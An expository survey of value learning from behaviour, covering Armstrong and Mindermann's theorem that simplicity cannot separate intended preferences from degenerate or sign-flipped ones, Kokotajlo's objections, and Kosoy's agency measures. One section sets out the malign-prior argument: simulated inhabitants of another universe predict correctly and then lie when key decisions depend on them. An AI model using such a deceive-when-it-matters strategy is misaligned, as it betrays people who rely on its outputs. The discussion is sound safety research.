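The greedy pair is the reading in which she wants to do exactly what she does. The anti-greedy pair resembles the reading in which she hates cake, except that she hates everything she does, including walking home when the bakery is shut. The indifferent pair adds a fifth reading, in which she wants nothing.

The indifferent and greedy pairs imply that she never makes a mistake, while the anti-greedy pair implies that she makes one at every step. A helper that accepted the greedy pair would leave her regret at 20 a week. One that accepted the anti-greedy pair would keep her out of the bakery, which is good for her, but would also try to stop her from eating breakfast, going to work and seeing her friends.

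### How close they come to the shortest

Write K(p, R) for the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann consider four ways of converting one pair into another:

- Run p on R to get the policy π, then build the indifferent pair from π.
- Run p on R to get π, then build the greedy pair from it.
- Run p on R to get π, then build the anti-greedy pair from it.
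- Reverse both p and R.

Each conversion is a short piece of code. In most programming languages, picking the action with the highest reward takes a loop, a comparison and somewhere to store the best action so far. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if no conversion F adds more than c bits to the description length of any pair:

K(F(p, R)) ≤ K(p, R) + c

Any universal language meets this condition for some c, because a program for the conversion can go in front of any program for a pair. A language counts as reasonable without qualification if its c seems intuitively low enough. (As with Neth's "gruesome" languages, this is a judgement, not a theorem.)

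They then prove that all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest compatible pair. Let (p₀, R₀) be the shortest pair compatible with π. Each of the first three conversions runs the planner on the reward function and keeps only the resulting policy. Since p₀ produces π when run on R₀, applying the conversions to (p₀, R₀) gives the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs for π. Each conversion adds at most c bits, so each of these pairs is at most c bits longer than (p₀, R₀).

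The proof for sign-flipped pairs is shorter. Reversing (p, R) gives (−p, −R) and adds at most c bits. Reversing (−p, −R) gives back (p, R) and also adds at most c bits, so the two description lengths differ by at most c. This applies to the intended pair too, so an account that reverses everything the person wants is nearly as simple as the right one, and may be simpler.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that complexity fails to distinguish a reasonable reward function from its negative, which is slightly stronger than what they prove. With c = 20, their theorem would allow a gap of ten bits, which means odds of 1,024 to 1 under the universal prior. In a particular language, the prior could therefore favour the intended pair over its reverse by a useful margin, but the theorem equally allows it to favour the reverse by that margin.

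### The arithmetic for one policy

Suppose that the woman's whole policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, that each construction adds at most 20 bits, and that the intended pair takes 1,200. On the intended pair, she prefers her health and gives too much weight to whatever is near. The figures are small to keep the arithmetic simple. (Twenty bits is less than three typed characters, and a real person's policy would take far more than 1,000.)

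| Explanation | Bits | Prior weight compared with the intended pair |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy pair | At most 1,020 each | At least 2^180 times as much |
| Intended pair | 1,200 (assumed) | 1 |
| Sign-flipped version of the intended pair | 1,180 to 1,220 | Between 2^−20 and 2^20 times as much |

The odds against the intended pair are at least 2^180 to 1, or about 1.5 × 10^54 to 1, when it is compared with any one of the degenerate pairs. Further observation does not change these odds, because the intended pair and the degenerate pairs all predict her behaviour perfectly. When the observer knew how she turned wants into choices, her actual reward function could overcome a 200-bit disadvantage in 280 choices, but with the planner unknown, no number of choices can overcome the intended pair's 180-bit disadvantage.

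An agent of Dewey's kind, which averages over all the candidates, would copy her. Under the indifferent pair, both actions are equally good. Buying is better by 1 under the greedy pair and worse by 1 under the anti-greedy pair, so the two cancel if their descriptions are equally long. But if the greedy pair takes 1,020 bits to describe and reversing it takes two more, the anti-greedy pair has only a quarter of its weight, and buying has the higher average. Walking past is better by 4 under the intended pair, but that pair's weight is 2^180 times smaller than the greedy pair's, too small to change the result. The agent therefore buys the cake every evening, which is the mimicry that Christiano warned about.

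This conclusion depends on the figure of 1,200, which nobody has proved. No compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy, because running the planner on the reward function gives the policy. The theorems show that the degenerate pairs are close to this minimum, but they set no higher minimum for the intended pair. If the intended pair took 1,000 bits, each degenerate pair could be up to 20 bits longer, and the prior could favour the intended pair over each of them by as much as a million to 1.

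Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended pair is much more complex than the simplest pair, because an account of someone's biases has to contain many details that the policy does not determine.

### Why simplicity helps with prediction

Results of this kind are called *no free lunch theorems*, after work by David Wolpert and William Macready in the 1990s. They proved that no method of searching for the best option does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Similar theorems cover learning from examples. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that a simplicity prior can generally get round such theorems, so its failure to identify what a person wants is notable.

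The escape works best for learning from examples. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, trace the original no free lunch theorem to the assumption that every pattern is equally probable. Under that assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies, and five purchases in a row would leave the chance of a sixth at 50%. Solomonoff's prior gives regular patterns more weight, so some method can do better than chance.

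Lattimore and Hutter call their first theorem to this effect "extremely weak". Their stronger result also needs well-chosen examples. Suppose a rule puts the first eight of 16 items in one class and the last eight in another. A learner that sees only the first eight will probably conclude that all 16 belong to the same class, since that is the simplest rule that fits, and so misclassify the last eight. If a coin toss decides which items the learner sees, the learner will probably find the right rule.

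There is also evidence that real data suit a preference for simplicity. At most about one string of bits in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more, but Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found that real datasets are highly compressible. Neural networks designed for images could even compress the labels in tables of unrelated data, such as records of airline delays. Language models, including untrained ones with random settings, gave higher probability to simpler sequences. Sterkenburg would still count a preference for simplicity as a restrictive assumption that succeeds in some circumstances and fails in others. In prediction, though, people can test whether the assumption suits their data by holding some of it back.

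Simplicity helps less when the task is to search for the best option. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work on this problem as their example of simplicity defeating a no free lunch theorem, but the benefit it found was small. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, proved that some methods beat others under the universal prior, but that none does very well. This is because of functions that are zero everywhere except at one point. With a million possible points, describing such a function takes only about 20 bits beyond a fixed overhead, so the prior gives it substantial weight. Yet finding the point takes about 500,000 tries on average, whatever the method. Simplicity therefore did not overcome no free lunch theorems in general, even before anyone applied it to inferring what people want.

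Inferring what someone wants has a further difficulty, because compatible pairs never disagree about anything the person does. By contrast, two rules for sorting items will eventually disagree about some item, and a search will eventually find the best point or fail to. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares such pairs to general relativity and a rival theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. A physicist can leave that choice open unless they care about the angels' welfare, but anyone trying to help a person has to settle what that person wants.

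A commenter on the essay used heroin to illustrate the danger. People who try it often then behave as though they want it. An observer could therefore conclude that everyone wants heroin and that not trying it is a mistake. With a suitable model of error, this account would predict people's behaviour as well as the ordinary one.

### Charging for time and splitting the description

The greedy pair is an inefficient way to produce behaviour. Its planner checks the reward for every available action, and R_π runs the whole policy each time to check whether the policy selects that action. With two actions, this takes about twice as long as running the policy once. A complexity measure that counts running time might therefore penalise the greedy pair.

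Armstrong and Mindermann examine two such measures in an appendix, Levin's Kt and a harsher one called KT. Write ℓ(p) and ℓ(R) for the lengths of the programs that produce the planner and the reward function, and t for the time they take to produce the behaviour. Each measure takes the minimum over all suitable programs:

Kt(p, R) = min [ℓ(p) + ℓ(R) + log₂ t]

KT(p, R) = min [ℓ(p) + ℓ(R) + t]

Under Kt, doubling the running time adds only one bit to the greedy pair's complexity. Under KT, each step counts as much as a bit, so a policy that takes 5,000 steps to run would add about 5,000 bits. Neither measure puts the indifferent pair at a disadvantage, because its planner ignores the rewards and runs the policy once. That takes about as long as the policy itself, and every other compatible pair also has to produce that policy somehow.

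Armstrong and Mindermann can extend their result to the greedy pair if planners may read a reward function's program as well as run it. A modified planner first checks whether the program has the form "1 for whatever this policy selects, 0 otherwise". If it does, the planner runs the policy once and does what it selects; otherwise, it compares rewards as usual. This planner gives the same results as the ordinary greedy planner, but takes little longer than the policy when the program has that form. The same trick works for the anti-greedy pair. They only sketch the proof, but the result for the indifferent pair does not need the trick, and one degenerate pair that takes little longer to run than the policy is enough to cause the problem.

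Other repairs restrict how complexity is divided between the planner and the reward function. Penalising only complicated reward functions favours the indifferent pair, whose reward function could hardly be simpler. Penalising only complicated planners favours the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated excludes all three, but other degenerate pairs meet this requirement. For example, the woman might want to do exactly what she does on even-numbered days of the month, but want nothing and follow her habits on odd-numbered days. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that this may not be the simplest pair that qualifies, but they see no reason to expect a reasonable pair to be simpler.

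They also suggest that no form of simplicity will be enough, which is more than they prove. Rohin Shah, who republished Armstrong's essay in a series on learning values, noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It does not clearly extend to every penalty that machine learning researchers use to keep models simple, although Shah took it as evidence that those would fail too.

### Early criticism

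The conference published three anonymous reviews of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper. One reviewer praised it for giving a theoretical reason to do more work on modelling human irrationality. Another said that researchers already knew about ambiguity in reward functions and that existing methods still performed well enough. The same reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without studying any humans. This complaint has more force against the paper's conjecture, which depends on what people are like, than against its theorems, which need no experiments.

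The third reviewer, whose objections were the most detailed, thought Everitt and colleagues had already proved the regret bound. Armstrong and Mindermann replied that the earlier work was unrelated to inferring rewards. The reviewer disagreed, since the robot in that work is also trying to find out the true reward function. The reviewer advised them to put less emphasis on the bound and more on the argument about simplicity, which was new.

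That argument also had a gap. In the version under review, Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the intended pair contained more than five times a constant C of information beyond the policy. The reviewer thought they had picked five to make the proof work, and pointed out that they had given no upper limit for C. Their response persuaded the reviewer that the intended pair probably was complex, and the reviewer raised the paper's score.

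The final version still gives no upper limit for its constant, c. In the worked example, the degenerate pairs are certain to be shorter than the intended pair only if the constructions add fewer than 200 bits. If they could add 300, the degenerate pairs might take as many as 1,300 bits, and the intended pair, at 1,200, could be shorter.

Readers of Armstrong's essay asked whether a few obvious facts could rule out the wrong accounts of a person's wants when simplicity could not. One described picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich with it instead of causing an injury, and argued that this observation alone is enough to discard the accounts on which people want the opposite of what they choose. But it rules out those accounts only for someone who already knows that people would rather not be hurt. Armstrong replied that any particular wrong account is easy to rule out, but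 that a great many others would remain, many of them simpler than the intended one. Supplying enough facts to exclude them all would amount to writing out the person's wants by hand.

The final version of the paper also replaces the disputed assumption with the conjecture that, in a reasonable language, a reasonable pair is not close to the shortest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality. They do not define this formally, and they remark that a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem.

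## 2019: could the intended explanation still be the shortest?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the degenerate pairs are within a few bits of the shortest explanation of a person's behaviour, but not that the intended pair is longer. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who later became known for forecasts of AI progress, argued on an online forum that the intended pair might be the shortest, in which case Occam's razor would favour it. Armstrong and other readers replied.

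### Three reasons to expect a long explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann support their conjecture with three arguments, which they call mostly qualitative. The first is that human error is very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. This is *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number shifts a judgement towards it. A full account of someone's mistakes has to give the exact size of the effect for that person and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner-reward pair contains all this, because the person's regret in every state can be calculated from it. For the woman outside the bakery, the intended pair gives a regret of 4 for each purchase and a figure for everything else she does. The indifferent and greedy pairs give 0 everywhere.

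Armstrong and Mindermann think people tend to underestimate this complexity. They compare judging irrationality to social skills, which feel simple but are very hard to program.

The second argument is that people disagree about what is rational. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Even the order of the questions in a survey can change how people assess their own values. An account of the woman that one observer finds fair therefore contains information that is not in her policy, about that observer's culture, personality and recent past.

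The third argument is that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for inferring what people want from what they do. The most explicit attempt is economists' concept of revealed preference, which assumes that people choose what they want. Taken literally, it implies that anyone who misses an achievable goal wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this failure to find a rule as indicative but not as proof.

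### Longer than what?

Kokotajlo accepted the theorems but thought the three arguments did not support the conjecture. They show that the intended pair is long, but the conjecture requires it to be longer than the shortest program that produces the same behaviour. That program must be long too, because a brain is a huge, messy network that responds to a very varied world.

He called the remaining possibility the *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis*, under which the shortest way to produce a person's policy is to run the intended planner on the intended reward function. Every degenerate pair must include some program for the policy. If the hypothesis is true, the shortest such program is the intended pair, and each degenerate pair is the intended pair with a little extra code around it.

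A standard identity in the theory of description length makes the disagreement precise. Let π* be the shortest program for the policy π. For any compatible pair, apart from a small constant,

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*)

The last term is the number of extra bits needed to specify the pair once π* is known. It was 200 when the woman's intended pair took 1,200 bits. Under Kokotajlo's hypothesis it is close to zero, because π* already contains the planner and the reward function. For the degenerate pairs it is at most 20. The intended pair can therefore be the shortest only if the instructions for reading her wants and mistakes off π* take fewer than 20 bits, which is less than three characters of ASCII text.

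The argument from detail is much weaker here. If anchoring changes what people pay for chocolate, every program for their behaviour must include the size of the effect, so the detail adds to K(π) and lengthens all the explanations equally. Only information that doesn't affect behaviour adds to the last term. Armstrong's example on the forum was that anchoring is a bias and paying more for better-tasting chocolate is not.

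The argument from past failure is weak too. Kokotajlo pointed out that physicists have not finished their work either, and that they do not search by trying every program in order of length. Such a search is hopeless in practice, so nobody has had the shortest program for a person's behaviour, let alone tried to use it to infer what that person wants.

The argument from disagreement is stronger. Suppose that reasonable observers disagree about whether each of 30 of the woman's habits is something she wants or a mistake, and that every combination of answers is acceptable to someone. Then about a billion (2^30) acceptable pairs all produce the same policy. Fewer than 2^20 programs are shorter than 20 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of these pairs can have a last term below 20. For almost every observer, the degenerate pairs would be shorter than the pair that observer finds acceptable.

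Kokotajlo could answer that most of these observers are wrong, because facts about her brain determine which habits are mistakes. But the intended pair is defined as the one that people would accept as fair, so he would need a different definition and a reason to think that the shortest program satisfies it.

### The compressed files

In his main reply on the forum, Armstrong drew an analogy with compressed files. One file unpacks into a single image, which stands for the policy. A second file unpacks into the same image plus a complicated one, which stands for all the facts about the person's biases. If the complicated image is at least partly independent of the first, the second file has to be larger.

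Kokotajlo replied that this assumes the biases are independent of the policy, which was the point in dispute. If his hypothesis is true, the shortest program for the policy already contains the facts about the biases, so the second file needs no more space than the first. He added that a description can contain extra information without being longer. "A million 9s" is much shorter than the number it describes, yet it contains the English word "million", which the number does not.

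Armstrong granted that some simple construction might produce the biases from the policy. But he thought that anyone who believed this had to support the claim, and that the failure to find such a construction counted against it. The second point repeats the argument from past failure.

### The numbers if Kokotajlo is right

Suppose the hypothesis is true of the woman. Her policy still takes 1,000 bits, but so does the intended pair.

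| Explanation | Bits | Prior weight compared with the intended pair |
|---|---|---|
| Intended pair | 1,000 | 1 |
| Sign-flipped version of the intended pair | 1,005 | 1/32 |
| Indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy pair | 1,020 each | About one in a million each |

The degenerate pairs no longer matter. The sign-flipped version of the intended pair keeps 1/33, or about 3%, of the two pairs' combined weight, and no observation of her behaviour can reduce this share.

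A helper that averages over these two possibilities still does the right thing, because

(32/33) × R + (1/33) × (−R) = (31/33) × R

The average is a positive multiple of R, so it ranks courses of action in the same order as R. The helper leaves the cake in the shop, and her regret is 0. A helper that guards against the worst case without using probabilities would still toss a coin each evening.

However, if a different reference language made the flipped pair 5 bits shorter than the intended one, the average would be −(31/33) × R, and the helper would do the worst thing available in every situation. This is a change of only 10 bits, little more than one typed character. So even if the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true in one language, anyone relying on it needs a reason to trust that language.

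### Would the same argument defeat physics?

Kokotajlo also objected that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by initial conditions C and laws L, so that L(C) = E, just as p(R) = π. Degenerate explanations are as easy to build for the universe as for a person.

| | Explaining a person | Explaining the universe |
|---|---|---|
| What produces the result | A planner acting on a reward function | Laws acting on initial conditions |
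| First degenerate version | She wants nothing, and the planner contains the whole policy | The universe starts empty, and the laws contain every event |
| Second degenerate version | Her wants contain the whole policy, and the planner just obeys them | The initial conditions contain every event, and the laws do nothing |

One reader thought that the degenerate versions must lose on simplicity once there are billions of bits of data, since they have to list every event. Kokotajlo replied that they can instead include the shortest program that generates the events, which consists of the true laws and initial conditions, so they are only slightly longer than that program. He argued that if extra information alone were enough to stop Occam's razor from selecting the intended pair, it would also stop it from selecting the laws of physics, which few philosophers of science would accept.

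Armstrong answered that physicists try to predict what happens, including in experiments that nobody carries out. A physicist with unlimited data and reasoning power would have nothing left to do, but an observer who could predict the woman perfectly would still have to decide what she wants.

Kokotajlo objected that people also want to know what would have happened if things had been different, and for this they do need to separate laws from conditions. His example was whether anyone would have launched a nuclear weapon if the launch codes had appeared on the internet. If the laws contain every event, changing the conditions changes nothing, so one would conclude that publishing the codes would have been harmless. Another participant suggested using a predictor instead, by adding a video of the codes appearing online to its data and seeing what it predicts next, which doesn't require separating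 laws from conditions.

A different commenter gave the best reply to the analogy. Physical laws turn earlier events into later ones, so the history of the universe contains countless examples of the same laws acting on different inputs. If physicists require one rule that leads from each moment to the next, a rule that ignores its input fails almost immediately. A planner, by contrast, turns a reward function into a policy, and the observer sees only one policy and no reward functions. Because the planner is never applied to a second reward function, the observer can't rule out a planner that ignores its input.

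Kokotajlo also applied the analogy to sign-flipped pairs, arguing that if Occam's razor cannot distinguish a pair from its reverse, it cannot distinguish any theory from a version with two reversals that cancel out. Armstrong replied that the razor does work elsewhere, so preferences must be a special case. The gap in bits may be just as small in physics, but it is harmless there because a physicist uses both halves of the theory to make a forecast, so the reversals cancel. A helper keeps the reward function and discards the planner, so one reversal remains.

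The physics analogy shows that an explanation can contain more information without taking more bits, but it gives no positive reason to think that the shortest explanation of a person is the intended one.

### Taking people at their word

One commenter reread the paper and concluded that Armstrong and Mindermann had proved a sound theorem about the wrong problem. In the commenter's view, an explanation should have to fit all the evidence, including what people say about themselves, which has no equivalent in physics. People say that they would exercise instead of watching television if they were more rational, and they would deny that they want nothing. The commenter thought the theorem would apply to a mind drawn at random from all possible minds. For an alien from our own universe, though, an observer could also consider how the species evolved and what the alien seemed to say about its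 values.

Armstrong replied that a statement is also an act. The observer has to decide whether the speaker is telling the truth and what the words refer to, and cannot determine either from behaviour alone.

Armstrong's answer is right about the theorem, because the woman's policy already includes everything she will ever say. The commenter's proposal adds a requirement that such remarks be mostly true. That is sensible, and later methods use versions of it, but the requirement comes from the observer, not the simplicity prior.

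### Is there a reward function to find?

The most serious objection to Kokotajlo's hypothesis came from a commenter who would be astonished if a reward function in people's heads drove their behaviour. If none does, the shortest program for someone's behaviour would have nothing to do with planners and rewards. The shortest planner-reward pair would then be a degenerate one, made of that program plus the few bits needed to present it as a pair. Kokotajlo replied that this might be true but that the paper gave no argument for it.

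The same commenter argued that if a large number N of explanations are about as complex as the right one, the right one has only about a 1/N chance of being the shortest. Kokotajlo answered that the rivals are not random draws. Many of them are the right explanation with a pointless twist added, and a search that starts with the shortest programs reaches the original before the twisted versions. That is a fair answer if the rivals are built from the right explanation, but it does not help if the shortest program is a description of neurons that makes no reference to wants.

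Kokotajlo expected better theories of the brain to explain behaviour by many components that do not divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. He thought people would then have to argue about which components a helper should be faithful to and which it should try to improve on, and he suspected the argument would be partly philosophical. For this and other reasons he doubted his own hypothesis, and he claimed only that Armstrong and Mindermann had not refuted it.

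Armstrong held that describing someone as a planner with a reward function is the observer's choice, not a natural fact about the world. In a talk in July 2020, Armstrong imagined knowing an agent's design completely. Observations feed into a box labelled "knowledge", which influences a box labelled "preferences", and the two together produce an action. If someone erased the labels, an observer could put them back the other way round, because both boxes have the same kinds of connections. Daniel Filan, who was in the audience, asked whether a preference should mean something richer than anything in the head that affects decisions. Armstrong agreed. Each assumption about how preferences connect to knowledge and action rules out a huge number of readings, but the assumptions in the example still left far too many.

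Armstrong also explained why simple examples can mislead. A program that only searches for the best option is short and can be interpreted in few ways, so an observer needs little extra information to label its parts, and K(p, R | π*) in the identity above is small. Nobody knows how large it is for a person, but 20 bits can hold only very short instructions for finding wants in a brain.

Kokotajlo gave an example in which people do seem to infer what someone wants by favouring simpler explanations. A man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little, gives conspicuously and gives to ineffective causes. One explanation is that he does care and that several separate complications account for his behaviour. A simpler one is that he wants his friends, and himself, to believe that he cares. Many people would accept the second explanation because it is simpler.

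The case shows that simplicity plays a part in such judgements, but not that it is enough. The same reasoning applied to the woman favours "she wants cake" over an account that includes health, impatience and regret, and people who know her would reject that conclusion.

### A short program that runs through another universe

Kokotajlo had another reason for doubting his hypothesis. The universal prior does not depend on how long a program runs, so the shortest program for someone's behaviour might simulate an entire universe, and not necessarily ours. Suppose a universe with simple laws produces intelligent beings, who simulate our universe and write out the woman's policy in giant letters. "Run that universe until the letters appear, then read them" could be a very short program for her policy.

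This is a version of the *malign prior* argument, which *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) traces to a 2016 blog post by Christiano. Mark Xu set out the steps in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), using the example of predicting what a person will type next. One program that could make the prediction simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from the beginning. This may take fewer bits, because the universe started out simpler than any room in it, but the program must also specify where in the universe the typing is. A third simulates some other universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours.

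To show how an indirect way of writing a program can be shorter, Xu describes a version of the Python language in which programmers must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write nearly any program in it is to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and call the command that runs quoted text. Any safety features of the new language would then be lost, because the quoted program would run as ordinary Python.

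Xu uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, to estimate how many bytes it takes to specify a universe with inhabitants. The rules take about 6 bytes in a favourable language. A starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might take 8 more, and instructions for reading the output 2, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Xu's full range is 10 to 1,000 bytes. The observations that someone would have before using the prior for an important decision might come to a million bytes.

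The inhabitants could work out that their universe has some weight in the prior and that certain cells serve as its output. They could use those cells to predict our universe correctly for a long time, then give false predictions when an important decision depends on them. They could also concentrate on the cases they care about, which Xu guesses are one universe in a million to a billion (those that use a language favourable to them) and one decision in a thousand. This would multiply their influence in those cases by a billion to a trillion, which is worth 30 to 40 bits.

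Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then switches to lying need not be longer than one that never switches, because it contains no instruction to switch. It contains only the laws and starting state of a universe, and the universe's inhabitants come up with the plan to deceive. Inhabitants of different universes might push in different directions without cancelling one another out, because each extra bit halves a universe's weight, so one simple universe might dominate. A hundred equally simple ones could also share the influence by each acting with a probability of 1%.

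The computer scientist Cole Wyeth was sceptical for a long time and partly changed his mind in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He quotes a calculation by Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, that compares two programs for the same observations:

real planet: laws + starting conditions + directions to the planet

simulated planet: laws + the simulators' starting conditions + directions to the simulation

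If the laws are the same and the other parts are about equally long, each simulation has about the same weight as the real planet, so a trillion simulations would together outweigh it by a trillion to one.

Wyeth had objected that the simulators' program also has to pick out the right planet. He now thinks that most of this information doesn't have to be written into the program, because simulators would be interested only in places where someone makes decisions. A program for the real universe has to specify that the observations come from a thinking being and not from the inside of a star. This makes the program longer, and so less probable under Solomonoff's prior, because the prior is defined without assuming that its user is part of the universe being predicted.

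Wyeth still concludes that the prior is probably not malign in practice. The simulators' universe has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, since specifying a very late time may take too many bits. Its inhabitants must have enormous computing power and care a great deal about influencing other universes. The hypothesis also loses weight each time they could have interfered and nothing happens. Nobody has shown that any universe meets all these demanding conditions, so the argument that the prior is malign establishes little more than a possibility.

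Some writers think the argument does not need Solomonoff's theory. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) holds that a more general argument can replace the part that uses it. A review of Xu's essay finds the same danger in any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations, describes the world from its own point of view and can work out which universes probably contain simulators. A reader of the review replied that people do not think this way, since no cosmological argument would persuade them to stab their families.

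The argument poses a worse problem, in one respect, for inferring wants than for prediction. If simulators falsify a forecast, their hypothesis loses weight when the forecast fails. But any reward function is compatible with the woman's policy, so simulators could pair the correct policy with whatever reward function suited them, and nothing she did would count against that reward function. Xu discusses Christiano's related suggestion that people in a desperate situation might use Solomonoff's prior to construct a goal for the entire future. Xu expects that the result would probably represent the values of some simulated universe.

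Kokotajlo suggested a prior that also penalizes running time. Under Levin's measure Kt, that penalty may not be enough to rule out the detour through another universe. If the detour took 10^100 steps and a direct simulation of the woman took 10^25, the extra running time would add only about 249 bits, which is very little compared with the description of a real brain. A strict time limit would exclude the detour, but also any program that simulates our own universe from the beginning.

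## 2018 to 2023: scoring a goal by how well behaviour serves it

Every compatible pair of planner and goal reproduces the woman's behaviour exactly, so a simplicity prior can separate the pairs only by their length. Some researchers kept the prior but no longer allowed every possible planner. They fixed a standard of competence and measured how well the behaviour meets it for each possible goal. A goal that she serves badly then gets little support, however short its description is.

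### Goal-seekers and mechanisms

In *Agents and Devices*, Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg start from a distinction that the philosopher Daniel Dennett drew. An observer can predict a system mechanically, from how it responds to its inputs, or by assuming that it has goals and pursues them sensibly. A falling stone is easier to predict mechanically, because "it wants to reach the ground" leaves the shape of its path unexplained. The neural network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is the opposite case. A mechanical description of it is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A thermostat sits on the border, since both kinds of description are about equally simple. (*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) defends the study of such borderline cases, on the grounds that a theory should explain in what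 sense even a thermostat behaves like an agent.)

Orseau and colleagues start with even odds between the two kinds of explanation and compare them using Bayes' rule, averaging over all the mechanisms and all the goal-seekers they consider. They tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their mechanisms react only to what is in front of the triangle and to its last move. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are more than 10^14 possible rules. Their goal-seekers head for one of the four balloons and sometimes slip. The table gives their results in bits, and the explanation with fewer bits is more probable.

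| Path | Bits as a mechanism | Bits as a goal-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 93 | 44 |
| 100 random moves | 204 | 208 |

The detour to the blue balloon nearly doubles the length of the trip, but the odds are still about 100,000 to 1 that the triangle has a goal, because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. For the path that changes direction, whether the triangle appears to have a goal depends on how steady goals are assumed to be. The figure of 44 bits comes from a model in which goal-seekers occasionally change their minds. If they must keep one goal throughout, the figure rises to 133 bits, and the mechanism is easily the better explanation.

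A mechanism in this sense is a rule for acting that doesn't depend on wants, much like the indifferent pair. The comparison works on the grid because both lists are restricted. In particular, the list of goal-seekers includes none whose goal is to do exactly what it does.

With the universal prior over everything a computer can describe, the mechanism and goal-seeker explanations score almost equally. Orseau and colleagues point out that a mechanism can then contain a planning routine, which they call an "interpreter", so describing a goal-seeker as a mechanism adds at most the length of that routine. Conversely, any mechanism can be described as a goal-seeker whose goal is to follow the mechanism's own rule. Neither explanation can therefore be favoured by more than a fixed number of bits. As a remedy, Orseau and colleagues suggest using the speed prior to penalise mechanisms for running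 time. But this scheme doesn't penalise goal-seekers for planning, so nearly everything might then look like a goal-seeker. To compensate, they suggest counting each bit of a goal's description twice, which is an adjustment made by hand.

### Kosoy's weighting formula

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy rejects Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that nobody can infer a person's goals from behaviour alone. Her proposal depends on how hard it would be to serve a goal as well as the person does.

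Let U be a utility function, which here scores a whole course of events between 0 and 1, and let V(π, U) be the score that policy π can expect. Now draw another policy, π′, at random. The weight of U is

weight(U) = 2^(−K(U)) / P[V(π′, U) ≥ V(π, U)]

Taking logarithms gives a score in bits:

score(U) = log₂(1 / P[V(π′, U) ≥ V(π, U)]) − K(U)

If one random policy in 1,024 serves U as well as the woman does, she gets 10 bits for success, minus the length of U. Kosoy draws the random policies from a universal prior, so a policy whose shortest program is k bits long has a probability of about 2^(−k).

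The formula deals with the degenerate explanations. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy serves it equally well, so the probability that a random policy does at least as well as the woman's is 1, and she gets no credit for success. If she serves U better than almost any random policy, she serves the reverse of U worse than almost any, and again gets no credit. The last degenerate goal is to do exactly what she does, which scores 1 if a policy matches hers throughout and 0 otherwise. Hardly any random policy matches hers, so her success score is enormous, but the goal has to contain her whole policy, and the penalty for that length cancels the score.

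Suppose, as before, that her policy takes 1,000 bits. Suppose also that her actual goal takes 200 bits and that one random policy in 2^230 serves it as well as she does.

| Goal | Bits for success | Bits of description | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her actual goal | 230 | 200 | 30 |
| Zero everywhere | 0 | About 10 | About −10 |
| Her actual goal, reversed | About 0 | About 200 | About −200 |
| Doing exactly what she does | About 1,000 | At most 1,020 | About −20 or higher |

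The reversed goal scores lower because the formula excludes a planner that always picks the worst option. Kosoy in effect fixes the planner by assuming that people serve their goals better than chance. An observer who assumed they do worse than chance could instead divide by the chance of doing as badly as the person observed, and the reversed goal would then score higher.

### The agency measure of 2023

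The version in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also infers the person's beliefs. A universal machine M stands for them, because each such machine has its own version of Solomonoff's prior. Write V_M(π, U) for the score that π can expect if those beliefs are right. The measure of how much agency a policy shows is

g(π) = max over U and M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)]

where the minimum runs over the policies π′ with V_M(π′, U) ≥ V_M(π, U). (Strictly it is a supremum, since no single U and M need reach the maximum.) In place of the chance of drawing a policy as good as hers, this formula uses the length of the shortest one. Kosoy lists the logarithm of the weighting formula as a variant, slightly prefers g, and leaves open whether they agree up to a constant.

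Kosoy reads g as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. g can exceed K(π) by at most a constant, and changing the reference language also changes g by at most a constant. AIXI, the ideal agent, has infinite g because no program can serve its goal as well as AIXI does. Computable policies can have arbitrarily high g.

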